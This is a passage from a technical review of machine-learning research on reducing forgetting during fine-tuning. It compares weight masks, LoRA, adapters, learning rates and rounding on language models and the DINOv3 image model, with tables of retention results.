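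Answer format matters on Llama too. The most common failure the researchers saw was a model using the response format of its training set for questions that needed a different one. Some models trained with LoRA or DoRA repeated frequent phrases instead of answering, and some fully fine-tuned models ended their reply at once. GaLLoP seems to avoid these failures reliably. Over 20 random seeds with PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, it had the highest median accuracy and the least variation. That is useful, but the seven other sets are new only relative to the fine-tuning data, since the web text used in pretraining contains similar kinds of question.

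Yamaguchi's group ran a smaller test that combines an old skill with new input. They told the adapted models, in the target language instead of English, to translate English sentences, and scored the results with a strict check adapted from IFEval. Averaged over the five languages, the original 7-billion-weight model and the SSU models both passed 51% of the time, compared with 17% for full fine-tuning and 8% for AdaLoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore taught the model more of each language but made it worse at following instructions in that language. SSU's effect varied by language, with the pass rate rising from 80% to 91% in Igbo and falling from 77% to 63% in Hausa.

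### Images after training on 3D objects

Aguilar's experiment with the image transformer DINOv3 avoids the problem of answer format. The model turns each photograph into a vector, and the test labels the photograph using the 20 nearest vectors from a set of 2,000 reference photographs. The test uses no written answers or trained classifier, so a fall in accuracy means that the vectors themselves have become less useful. The photographs belong to 100 categories, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.01.

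For the 3D objects, a small new component grouped each object's 1,024 points and converted them into tokens for DINOv3. Training was deliberately harsh, with three times as many passes through the data as the standard recipe and ten times the learning rate.

| What training could change in DINOv3 | Photographs | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.728 | – |
| Every weight | 0.025 | 0.871 |
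| All except attention | 0.097 | 0.887 |
| The same, with a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights frozen | 0.187 | 0.888 |
| The same, with 35.2% chosen by drift-value | 0.440 | 0.882 |
| Only small added adapters | 0.373 | 0.875 |
| Only new units in each feed-forward layer | 0.725 | 0.868 |

The models learned the 3D objects about equally well, so their photograph scores are comparable. The drift-value mask kept more than twice as much of the original accuracy as the random mask, but still lost about 40% of it. If a developer can accept feed-forward layers that are 10% wider, adding new units looks like a better way to keep pretrained features than any of the masks.

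Freezing the original weights isn't enough by itself, though. The adapters, small modules inserted after each feed-forward block, had about as many weights as the new units and also left the original network unchanged. The model still lost almost half its accuracy on photographs, because the adapters stayed active when it processed them.

The experiment is the best evidence here about the quality of the features, but it covers one model and one collection of photographs. Its result also depends on training at ten times the standard learning rate. At three times the standard rate, freezing attention alone left image accuracy only 0.074 below the original, and drift-value's lead over a random mask was 0.009, too small to distinguish from chance.

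### Would any limit on change do as well?

That last result raises a rival explanation, which is that a mask may preserve abilities simply because it limits how far the model moves from its pretrained weights. If so, a lower learning rate or a method such as LoRA should work just as well, and it shouldn't matter which weights the mask freezes. The comparison is fair only if the models learn the new task equally well, because training less also reduces forgetting.

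Aguilar's experiments with invented facts allow such a comparison. The table shows retention at the usual learning rate of 0.0001 and at half that rate. Most of the half-rate figures are calculated from the published gains.

| Frozen weights | Qwen3-1.7B, usual rate | Qwen3-1.7B, half rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, usual rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.405 | 0.306 | – |
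| Attention | 0.356 | 0.489 | 0.338 | 0.510 |
| Attention + random | 0.426 | 0.518 | 0.446 | 0.547 |
| Attention + drift-value | 0.502 | 0.546 | 0.524 | 0.603 |

After full fine-tuning at half the usual learning rate, Qwen3-1.7B kept far more and still learned 99% of the facts. Both models kept at least as much with a random mask at half the rate as with the drift-value mask at the usual rate. The VGG-8 image classifier also kept more after full fine-tuning at a low rate than after fine-tuning at a high rate with 40% of its neurons frozen. Lowering the learning rate may therefore give the same benefit as a mask, so it makes sense to try that first.

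Ordinary 16-bit rounding also limits change, because it discards small updates. With the same drift-value mask, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 0.625 under ordinary rounding and 0.524 under random rounding, and it learned 98.9% of the facts both times. That difference of 0.101 is larger than the 0.078 gain from using the drift-value mask instead of a random one on that model.

However, limiting change can't be the whole explanation. Adam moves each weight by a roughly similar amount, so two masks of the same size should allow similar total movement, yet the two masks gave very different results on DINOv3. The choice of weights also added 0.056 at the lower rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 0.028 on Qwen3-1.7B, which doesn't pass Aguilar's test. A stricter experiment would match the runs on how far the weights moved as well as how many could move.

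The short run on Igbo text described earlier supports the same conclusion. Full fine-tuning still lowered OLMo 2's arithmetic accuracy from 79.6% to 68.5%. Accuracy fell to 72.9% with random columns frozen and to 78.3% with SSU.

LoRA instead limits each matrix's update to a few directions. It has a reputation for forgetting less and learning less, and Aguilar's results with Qwen3-0.6B show how closely the two can be linked. At a learning rate of 0.00002, LoRA's retention was 0.444, almost the same as the original model's, but it learned only 70.5% of the facts. Another LoRA run learned 98.9%, but its retention was 0.384. The next table compares LoRA with the drift-value mask in runs where both methods learned nearly all the facts.

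| Model | Mask: retention | Mask: facts learned | LoRA: retention | LoRA: facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.448 | 97.3% | 0.384 | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.625 | 98.9% | 0.572 | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.502 | 99.0% | 0.513 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.558 | 99.1% | 0.536 | 99.0% |

The mask did clearly better than LoRA on the first two models, with no clear difference on the others. In those two comparisons the mask runs used random rounding, which puts them at a disadvantage. The mask may therefore have a modest advantage at equal acquisition, but four comparisons on one kind of task aren't enough to be confident.

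LoRA doesn't always lead to less forgetting, either. In the IconQA test described earlier, the model trained with LoRA forgot more and learned less than the one trained with AWARe. DoRA came between them on both measures, keeping 84.7% of the old accuracy and scoring 84.5 on the new task. AdaLoRA is harder to reconcile with the idea that less learning means less forgetting. In Yamaguchi's tests, models trained with AdaLoRA barely learned the new languages, yet the smaller model lost more of its coding ability than it did with SSU.

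*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of choosing particular weights. The researchers taught SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct to recognise handwritten digits presented as text, then measured forgetting on commonsense questions and arithmetic. Their sparse adapters forgot less than QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision, even though they had more trainable weights. But random masking did about as well as their adapters. A sparse update may therefore cause less forgetting than a low-rank one even when the weights are chosen without an importance score. The number of trainable weights is also a poor guide to forgetting when comparing different kinds of methods.

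### Is the knowledge in the frozen weights?

A successful mask may not show where a model keeps its knowledge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, infer that it does for attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They define a task's heads as those whose removal lowers performance on it most. To find these heads with little compute, they train the model for 20 steps on 100 examples and select the heads whose weights change most. They then train only those heads, reasoning that freezing the others preserves the broader pretrained knowledge encoded in them.

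Removing a head shows whether the model needs it for a task, but not whether the head stores what the task requires. A head that passes information between tokens could be essential to almost every task without storing any facts. Freezing has a similar limitation. If changing some weights harms old abilities more than changing others, those weights are risky to change under that training recipe, but they may either hold the knowledge or only carry signals that the rest of the network depends on.

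The DINOv3 adapters show that a model can keep its original weights and still lose an ability. Whatever those weights stored was still there, but the model could no longer use it properly with the adapters in place.

Different masks can also protect old abilities equally well. Aguilar computed Fisher masks from separate samples of text. With 8 blocks of text per sample, the masks from two samples shared about 61% of their frozen weights, and with 512 blocks they shared about 86%. Retention was almost identical, at 0.510 and 0.512. If the mask marked the particular weights that held the old abilities, changing so much of it should have changed retention.

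The content of the calibration text also hardly mattered for any of the three scores. Over 108 paired runs per score, using encyclopedia articles instead of random tokens improved retention by 0.012 for Fisher and 0.001 for SSU, and lowered it by 0.002 for drift-value. Random tokens contain no facts or arguments, so a mask computed from them can't be selecting the weights that hold particular knowledge. It may instead select weights whose inputs are active on almost any text, as suggested earlier. That would explain why protection extends to abilities missing from the calibration data, and it would also mean that these masks reveal little about where any one ability is stored.
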